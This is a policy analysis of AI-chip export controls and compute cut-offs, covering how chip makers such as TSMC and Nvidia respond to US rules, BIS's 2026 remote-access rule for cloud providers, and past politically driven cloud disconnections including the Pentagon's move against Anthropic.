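Governments that don't fully trust either power are building their own data centres. The European Union has set aside €20 billion to support AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced processors each. In October 2025, South Korea's government and its largest companies arranged to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. India has gathered about 38,000 processors that its researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices.

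Running its own compute insures a country against a cut-off, and its government can roughly work out when that is worth the money. Suppose a country spends 100 a year on rented compute, running its own would cost 20 more, and a sudden cut-off would cost it 300. The extra spending is worth it if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above one in fifteen. Washington's reversals since 2025 have made that chance harder to estimate. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Tom's Hardware that companies deciding whether to build in a given country could find it under an embargo within a month or a year. According to the same article, some companies have held back, while others have hurried to build before the rules change.

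The insurance has a large gap, because most of these data centres run on American chips, which their owners could not replace or add to after a cut-off. A Malaysian analyst expects cloud companies to buy from several makers, which helps if Nvidia runs short, but AMD and Google are subject to the same government's rules. In Malaysia, the November rule may reduce the amount of compute that American companies do not control. Qualifying American companies do not need the new licences, and *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts expect demand to shift towards them.

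Making chips at home would close more of the gap, but few partners can attempt it. Japan has committed more than a trillion yen to Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce some of the world's most advanced chips from 2027. South Korea has its own AI-chip designers and two of the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory, Samsung and SK hynix. But Rapidus has to buy its extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML, and the Korean memory makers' factories use American equipment that the foreign direct product rule covers.

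## How chip makers respond

Governments write export rules, but companies decide which chips to ship, and officials see only a small part of that trade. A cut-off therefore depends on firms following the rules without also refusing sales the rules allow, and chip makers have money at stake whether they sell too much or too little.

### When a sale is worth the risk

Suppose a company is considering a doubtful sale. Let S be the profit on it, d the chance that the government catches a breach, F the penalty and R the political cost, such as hostile hearings or a harsher law. A company that cares only about money withholds if

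S < d × F + R.

If a chip maker would earn a profit of 10 from a sale, with a 5% chance of being caught and a penalty of 300, the expected penalty is 15 and the company withholds the chips even if selling has no political cost. If the penalty is 100, the expected penalty is 5, so the company sells unless the political cost is above 5.

S can be much smaller than the price suggests. A company whose factories are full can supply a doubtful customer only by supplying less to another, so S is the difference between the profits from the two sales, which may be close to zero.

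The size of the fine varies a lot. In April 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei over $1.1 billion worth of drives after its two main rivals had stopped. BIS said this was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine of twice the profit deters a company only if it expects to be caught more than half the time. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million. This was the maximum administrative fine the law allowed, twice the value of the goods. If the profit was 30% of the price, a 15% chance of being caught would have been enough to deter the sale.

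The same maximum fine deters Nvidia less because its profit margin is higher. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so the chance of being caught would have to be above 37% for the fine alone to deter a sale. But BIS can also bar a company from receiving American goods, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Those threats matter more than any fine to a firm that depends on American technology.

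A company has five ways to respond.

| Response | What the company does | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Stops the sales that the law forbids | The expected penalty exceeds the profit |
| Redesign | Sells a weaker product that the rule allows | Buyers still want the weaker product |
| Lobby | Tries to change the rule or obtain a licence | The market is worth far more than the lobbying costs |
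| Leave | Stops selling to the market, including lawful products | Profits there have shrunk or the political cost has grown |
| Over-comply | Refuses some lawful sales | The company cannot tell which sales are safe |

### TSMC and Huawei

TSMC promptly obeyed the May 2020 US export rule on Huawei, though Huawei provided about 14% of its revenue. It took no new orders from Huawei after that and shipped the last chips in mid-September, when the grace period ended. If TSMC had defied the rule, it could have lost the American tools and software that its factories need. Complying did it little financial harm because other customers wanted the capacity, and its revenue rose by a quarter that year.

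Chip makers found it harder to deal with customers that might be buying for somebody else. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part, and told the US government. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei. The think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors for Huawei without dealing with it directly. Huawei's newer 910C combines two of them, so TSMC's failure to identify one customer may have given Huawei enough for about a million 910Cs, more than the 600,000 it planned to make in 2026.

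In November 2024 TSMC told Chinese designers that it would stop making their most advanced AI chips. It was probably following an order. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had required the halt in an "is informed" letter, a private notice that binds a single company. The first press reports had treated the halt as TSMC's own decision, which made it look like over-compliance.

A rule BIS issued in January 2025 requires foundries to presume that any chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless the designer has official approval or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors. Huawei's purchases have therefore made it harder for honest designers without approval to get advanced chips made.

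Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the investigation. A $1 billion fine would be less than 3% of its 2024 profit, which is another reason to think access to American tools matters more to TSMC than fines do.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips to fit American rules. The October 2022 controls limited both how fast chips could compute and how fast they could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limits to allow AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The department stopped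 the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, 16 months later, under her successor.

Each redesign was legal and gave Chinese developers a year or more of supply that officials had not intended. The redesigns also let Nvidia keep Chinese programmers using its software. A redesign is a partial failure for the coalition until officials update the rule.

Demand for these weaker products depends on what else buyers can get. When Nvidia launched the RTX 6000D in mid-2025, large Chinese companies found it expensive for its performance and hoped that Washington would soon allow something better. But by October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies mainly want the cards to run trained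 models.

The three companies will probably not get most of the chips they ordered. One person told Reuters that partners might receive only 5–10% of what they requested, since Nvidia is expected to use much of its 2027 capacity at TSMC for its newest data-centre chips. On that estimate, the three companies' orders would bring in $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and the global shortage would keep more chips out of China than American law does.

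### Nvidia's lobbying

For most of this period Nvidia also tried to change the rules. In 2025 it asked to sell China a modified version of its Blackwell chip, and Huang lobbied for months before Trump allowed the H200. The company also led the 2025 campaign against the GAIN AI Act. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, told Huang in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. That figure, if right, is about 0.1% of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in the last full quarter before the licence requirement.

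Huang told the senators that the best chips should go to American companies first, which was the purpose of the bill. He did not recall calling the bill "detrimental". His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) says that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is "to comply fully". A company can lobby the government and still obey it, and Nvidia has mostly done both. Such lobbying is a danger for a coalition because a target can expect the supplier to push for the return of supply, whether or not the target concedes anything.

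### Nvidia stops shipping to China

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Hopper is the chip family that includes the H200. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

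On 16 November, the day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to American chips abroad.

Washington had licensed the halted sales, so the expected legal penalty for making them was close to zero. The decision to halt them must have come from a low S, a high R or an unpublished order.

S was probably low. At its average margin, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $1.8 billion on $2.4 billion of sales, and the government's 25% charge would take up to a third of that if Nvidia paid it. Nvidia also had other customers waiting. The bank Jefferies forecast that the new remote-access rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue because demand was "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

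Beijing had reduced S further by keeping most of the chips out. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped. The sales figures are consistent with this. If Nvidia had booked all 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong as sales that quarter, the $2.4 billion total would work out to $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs. The total fits much better with the purchases of about 10,000 chips each that several Chinese companies made. Somebody was probably left with a very large unsold stock, which is a good commercial reason to stop adding to it.

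Nvidia's political risk was high and rising. On the day of the call, its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told AFP that Nvidia seemed to want to "reassure regulators that compliance comes first", according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Investors had reason to care more about this risk than about the Chinese sales. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had put Nvidia's value at $4.5 trillion. A political dispute that cut that value by 1% would cost shareholders $45 billion, or 25 times the quarter's gross profit on licensed chips.

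The timing is weaker evidence of a political motive than it looks. Reports that Nvidia was tightening its checks on partners had appeared by early November, before Huang resigned, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* shows. The lack of Chinese data-centre revenue in Nvidia's forecast doesn't reveal a decision either, because its August forecast also assumed none and Nvidia then made $2.4 billion in such sales. The only new information was Kress's statement that shipments had stopped.

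A private government order is also possible, as the TSMC case shows, though Nvidia told investors about the letters it received in 2022 and 2025. The shipping dates would settle much of this. If deliveries to Hong Kong gradually stopped in the summer, Beijing's refusal is the most likely cause, whereas a sudden stop in the week of 12 November would suggest politics. Huang's return on 23 November is a partial test, because he had fought for these sales. Eastland reported in early December that Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

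The halt is therefore hard to classify. Nvidia left a lawful market, which was over-compliance if it mainly wanted to please Congress. But if it left because chips were piling up, the cut-off only coincided with a lack of customers.

### The buyer's government can refuse

Chinese companies still wanted the H200. In late October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight of them for more than six million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A worldwide shortage could explain part of the rise, but companies that had good substitutes would not pay such prices.

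Beijing's refusal deprives China of a lot of computing power. An H200 has about a quarter more total processing performance than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would provide more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

China's refusal of American chips is selective. In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials might let companies buy fewer than 200,000 Nvidia H200s to train models, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so Beijing would import what its industry cannot yet match and keep the rest of the market for domestic makers. Washington would then have leverage only through training chips.

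China had used the same approach against Micron, the American memory maker. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop selling server chips to Chinese data centres. Micron is the clearest case of a chip maker leaving part of the market, and it left because of a ban by its customers' government.

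### Samsung and SK hynix

The Korean memory makers have to satisfy both the United States and China because their Chinese factories need American tools and cannot be moved. Samsung makes a third or more of its flash memory, which stores data, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary memory (DRAM) in Wuxi.

Let H be the harm that Beijing would do to a company that withholds. The company then withholds only if

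S + H < d × F + R.

A chip maker that would earn 10 from a sale but expects the United States to impose costs of 15 for it would lose 5 by selling, so it withholds its chips if it has no plants in China. If it does have plants there, and Beijing could do 8 of harm to them in response to withholding, selling becomes the less costly choice.

Washington has leverage over the same plants. It exempted them from its October 2022 equipment controls for a year, then indefinitely in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that the exemptions would end on 31 December, and shortly before that date it granted permission for 2026 only. Annual permits give American officials a yearly chance to ask for concessions, but the risk that a permit will lapse also makes the plants less valuable to the companies, which weakens the threat of withholding it.

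China's ban on Micron showed that chip makers can face pressure from both Beijing and Washington. The Financial Times reported in April 2023 that Washington had asked Seoul to urge its companies not to fill the gap if China barred Micron. Samsung and SK hynix could have gained sales by replacing their American rival, but they needed American permission to keep their Chinese factories up to date.

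The December 2024 US restrictions on selling high-bandwidth memory to China hurt Samsung more than SK hynix. According to Reuters, China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. SK hynix had little to lose because it was selling most of its output to Nvidia. When a coalition needs both companies, the one with worse alternatives has a stronger reason to lobby for exceptions and will probably approach its government first.

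### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is wide enough to support almost any policy. DIGITIMES' estimate of Chinese demand cannot narrow it because it also counts legal trade.

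Court cases give firmer evidence, but only of schemes that failed. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Another case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* links to a report that a contractor has pleaded guilty in that case, which it values at $2.5 billion. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter before the halt.

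The defendants in these cases are mostly middlemen. A chip maker that sells to a reseller keeps its profit even if the reseller later breaks the law, so for the maker d × F can be close to zero while S is large. This changes only if the maker knew about the violation. American export law treats a company as knowing if it was aware that a violation was highly probable, including when it deliberately avoided finding out.

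Congress pressed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hard about Megaspeed. He testified that he learned of government investigations into it "sometime in 2024" and that Nvidia's general counsel put it on the company's "no sell" list in June 2025 (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). In November 2025 he said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintains that his earlier statements were truthful and that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

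Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of "willful blindness", a phrase close to the legal test. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that the department does not see the company as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

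Trump, by contrast, has supported the company. He helped to restore Huang and wrote during the hearing that Congress should end its inquiry if it finds nothing. Because the company has Trump's support but opponents in both parties in Congress, the political pressure on it could change with an election, and the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would raise the chance of discovery by directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. Congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the 2026 defence package, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts.

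One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within ten milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China. The method gives only a maximum distance, but that is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai.

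An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public hearing, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses. It probably changed its position more for political reasons than engineering ones, since the software already existed in 2025.

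*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to apply the new remote-access rules to servers worldwide. If that means the same checks in countries the rule does not cover, customers there will lose some lawful supply. Applying one procedure everywhere costs a large company less than working out which customers are exempt, so this over-compliance may last even if Washington later relaxes the rule.

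Tracking would also make it harder for a chip maker to claim it had no warning if its software had shown that a shipment had moved or that hundreds of chips had stopped reporting. That would raise d × F for the maker as well as the smuggler, and give other chip makers a reason to prefer a weak inventory check to a strong location check when the Commerce Department writes the details.

The requirement may also reduce lawful sales to China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia said its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely. A tracking law would strengthen Beijing's argument for keeping American chips out and make it harder for Chinese companies that still want the chips to argue for buying them.

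## How cloud providers respond

A cloud provider knows where its processors are because it runs the data centre that holds them, whereas chip makers need tracking software to learn where theirs have gone. The provider also keeps control of the processors after the customer has paid. It can stop a customer's work within minutes by suspending the account or revoking the digital keys that let the customer's programs connect.

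A developer cut off by its cloud provider may still save its model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under 15 minutes. Finding thousands of available chips elsewhere takes far longer. A developer that got no warning and kept no copy elsewhere would lose the model as well as access to the chips.

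### What a provider sees and whose law it obeys

A cloud provider knows which chips each customer uses, for how many hours, and how much data moves in and out. It does not normally read the customer's files, because contracts forbid it and many customers encrypt them, but the pattern of use can indicate what the customer is doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, while answering users' requests produces small separate jobs that rise and fall with the time of day. Because providers can see these patterns, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use them as record keepers and enforcers.

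A cloud provider that leases a whole hall of servers to a reseller sees only the reseller. A developer can also spread its work over several providers, none of which sees all of it.

Providers also answer to more than one government. Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands are subject to Dutch and EU law, but an American sanctions order binds Microsoft wherever it operates. Local ownership gives only partial protection, because American export law still applies to Nvidia chips in, for example, a Malaysian company's data centre.

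### The American rule of November 2026

For years that law did not cover renting computing capacity. BIS advised in 2009 that selling such capacity over a network was outside its rules because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes most of that gap. Under its main provision, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that it knows will give more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department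 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Cambodia.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. About 300 Blackwell chips also reach it, and they fill just over four of Nvidia's standard racks.

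That is a small but not trivial amount of compute for an AI developer in 2026. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months on 2,048 H800s. If the work scaled perfectly, 750 such chips could do it in about five months. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still train a model of late-2024 size abroad without its provider needing a licence, but it cannot train a model that needs ten times as much computation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the abandoned Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

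The rule counts "linked" data centres together if a network lets them share work as a single whole, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the text on whether separate customers count together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in one building, each uses about 8 million TPP, but together they use about 16 million.

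The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre lawfully bought chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs its permission, even though no chip has moved. Whoever holds the chips must get that permission, even if another company imported them. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. Data centres inside the United States seem to be exempt, because the licence requirement covers only exports and transfers within foreign countries.

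A supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must also check the customers' own customers. For example, a Singapore company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese firm counts as renting them for that firm.

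Chinese companies can still rent as much compute as they like for recommender systems. The rule exempts compute used only to rank, filter or suggest existing content, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This matters to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, such as text or images, and a provider that cannot see what its customers are running may have trouble proving that a cluster is used only for recommendations. Katten also found a contradiction between the rule's introduction, which gives recommender services 90 days before they need a licence, and the exception itself, which has no time limit.

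A data centre that already supplied Chinese customers with a "significant volume" of compute also has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying is not enough, so an operator that applies on time could still miss the deadline if officials are slow. BIS reviews these applications case by case but presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants to buy most such chips, so on paper Chinese companies have a better chance of renting them than of buying them.

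BIS also claims that some past deals were already illegal. It reads an older rule on sales "for" Chinese companies as covering any shipment to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, even if somebody else owned the chips. It invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deals "significant but contestable". Many operators had relied on BIS's advice that renting was outside the rules, and those that report themselves may be admitting to something a court would not call a violation.

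The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies however the chips will be used. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports of the sales. BIS will judge applications partly on how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as covered, except for its approved companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, in The Straits Times, describes a resulting two-tier market in Singapore that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators.

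It is unclear whether Congress has given BIS this much power. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to cloud services that has not become law, which suggests that officials thought they needed new legislation. But a company would find it difficult to challenge BIS in court, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, and the company would be suing the agency that decides its licences.

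### Providers with Chinese customers

Whether an operator obeys depends a lot on how much of its business is Chinese. Let x be the share of its profit that comes from Chinese customers above the threshold, and d the chance that Washington discovers an unlicensed service and ends the operator's supply of chips. Suppose that losing this supply eventually closes the business. Dropping the customers leaves the operator with 1 − x of its profit, while keeping them leaves it with 1 − d on average. It therefore drops them if

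d > x.

A large American cloud provider that earns 3% of its profit from such customers will drop them if it thinks the chance of discovery is even 4%. A small company that built its data centres for ByteDance and earns 80% of its profit from it may keep serving it unless it thinks discovery is very likely. Fines and criminal charges would lower both thresholds. The operators that Washington most wants to reach are therefore the hardest to deter, but they also have the strongest reason to apply for a licence.

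Suppliers and lenders acted before the cloud providers had decided how to respond. The server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia that shipments had stopped on Nvidia's instructions, according to a Financial Times report cited in Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*. The export rule allows sales to these countries with a licence, but suppliers that cannot yet get one have to stop shipping. An executive at one cloud company complained that nobody had explained how to apply, although the 90-day period had already begun.

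Banks had no duties under the rule, but they reacted just as quickly. Data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often against customer contracts and sometimes against the chips themselves, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. Many of those customers are Chinese. If serving them becomes illegal, the income that repays the loan stops, and the lender may also struggle to resell chips whose next buyer needs a licence.

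Banks suspended a planned $500 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a contract to supply ByteDance, and ByteDance may withdraw from the project. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of four loans, together worth $7.8 billion, that face delays or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by the end of November.

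One lender sought legal advice on a loan for a data centre in Japan that will serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Japan is not one of the countries where every shipment needs a licence, but the worldwide control on Chinese customers applies there if the contract exceeds the threshold. Lenders had begun to expect something like this before November. GMI Cloud, which wants to borrow $300 million for chips in Thailand to serve Tencent, faced a proposed clause requiring it to repay the whole loan at once if Washington put Tencent on a restricted list. With such a clause, a cut-off could bankrupt a provider that had done nothing illegal.

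The early effects therefore fell mostly on new capacity. The effects on existing services should become clearer at the February deadline, when operators must hold a licence, end the service or risk continuing without one.

### The case for leaving access open

Some people who want to keep China behind in AI would still let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A developer that rents pays a foreign company, cannot take the chips apart to copy them, and can lose access within hours. If it buys from Huawei instead, Washington has no control over the chips, and the money helps Huawei improve them. Renting also lets the provider observe large projects that would otherwise happen out of sight in China.

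Chinese companies' plans after the rule support the claim about Huawei. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. But the same sources say that Chinese factories cannot meet current demand, so in 2027 the extra money may raise prices and profits more than output. It would increase output more in later years if the chip makers spent it on new factories.

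Opponents of open access can point out that a laboratory keeps the models it has already trained when a provider cuts it off. Washington also gained little from what providers could observe while they had no duty to report it. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without issuing a final rule, and many of the providers serving China were not American.

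The Chinese developers' accounts suggest that losing access hurts them. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot AI warned that its major releases might take more than a year each instead of six months. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China". The start-ups' complaints call for the same caution as DeepSeek's, but Tencent's statement seems more credible because the company had little reason to alarm its shareholders.

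Much of the disagreement depends on how BIS handles licence applications. If it refuses nearly all of them, Washington gives up the power to cut off services, which advocates of access wanted to keep. If it grants licences that cap compute, forbid training or require regular reports, it could end a service by withdrawing one licence, which it could never do before. Case-by-case review allows either approach, and Chinese companies say they are waiting to see which BIS chooses before settling their budgets.

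### Four cut-offs, 2022 to 2025

Cloud companies had cut customers off under political pressure before the rule. Most of these cases involved email, storage and business software, which are easier to replace than thousands of AI chips, but the same companies also rent out compute.

| Case | Who pressed | Legal ground | How fast the provider acted | Whether service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
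| Russia, 2022 | Ukraine, Western governments and public opinion | Mostly the companies' own choice, until the EU banned some software in December 2023 | New sales stopped within two weeks, but many existing services ran until 2024 | No |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor, 2025 | The United States | American sanctions on him personally | Within about three months | No, he changed provider |
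| Nayara Energy, 2025 | The European Union | EU sanctions, which do not apply in India | Four days | Yes, eight days later |
| Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists and Microsoft's own staff | Microsoft's terms of service | Seven weeks | Not for the services it cut |

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked technology companies to leave Russia. Oracle announced on 2 March that it had suspended its operations there. Over the next eight days Microsoft stopped new sales, and Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Existing customers mostly kept their service. Microsoft did not tell Russian companies that it would shut off dozens of cloud products until the EU banned the supply of business-management and design software. The shutoff was set for March 2024, by which time customers had had two years to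 move to Russian providers. Russia's main AI developers, Yandex and Sberbank, ran their own data centres, so they had less to lose if cloud firms cut them off than if chip makers did.

In February 2025 Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped serving the court, though Microsoft acknowledged that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both accounts could be true if the court itself switched off his account to protect everyone else's. Either way, American sanctions against one official affected an institution in the Netherlands through its email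 supplier. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which is developed by a German state-owned company.

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, is 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off its email and other services on 22 July. Neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff. Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe and may have judged that losing one Indian customer would hurt it less than breaching EU sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled. This is the only one of the four cases in which service returned. It is also the only one in which the customer could sue in a court with authority over the provider and no order from the provider's home government prevented it from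 restoring service.

The Israeli case began on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After an outside review, Smith told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data and had relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. A provider can thus find enough evidence to act without reading a customer's data, but Microsoft looked for it only after the press reports. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, so Microsoft's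 action in September withheld little.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits on military use of its products, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

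Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from nearly all its compute, because it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all large Pentagon contractors. Anthropic, a US developer with no foreign government to help it, would have faced a more complete cut-off than any Chinese company has.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon read the order narrowly. Microsoft announced in early March that its lawyers had studied the designation and that it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon took the same position for work outside defence. The law that Hegseth relied on lets the defence secretary keep a risky supplier out of certain military contracts, but not decide whom contractors may serve in the rest of their business. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

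The providers also had a financial reason to keep serving Anthropic. It was one of the three companies' biggest AI customers, and Amazon and Google owned parts of it, so the providers could lose a lot of money by complying with an order that probably had no legal force. But the government was also an important customer, and it could have punished them by awarding contracts to others. If Anthropic had been small, its suppliers might have found it easier to drop the company than to hire lawyers to study the statute.

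Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended both Trump's instruction to the agencies and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. At the hearing the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's announcement had no legal effect on contractors' unrelated business. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different statute. Under these early rulings, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own contracts but could not cut the company off from its suppliers.

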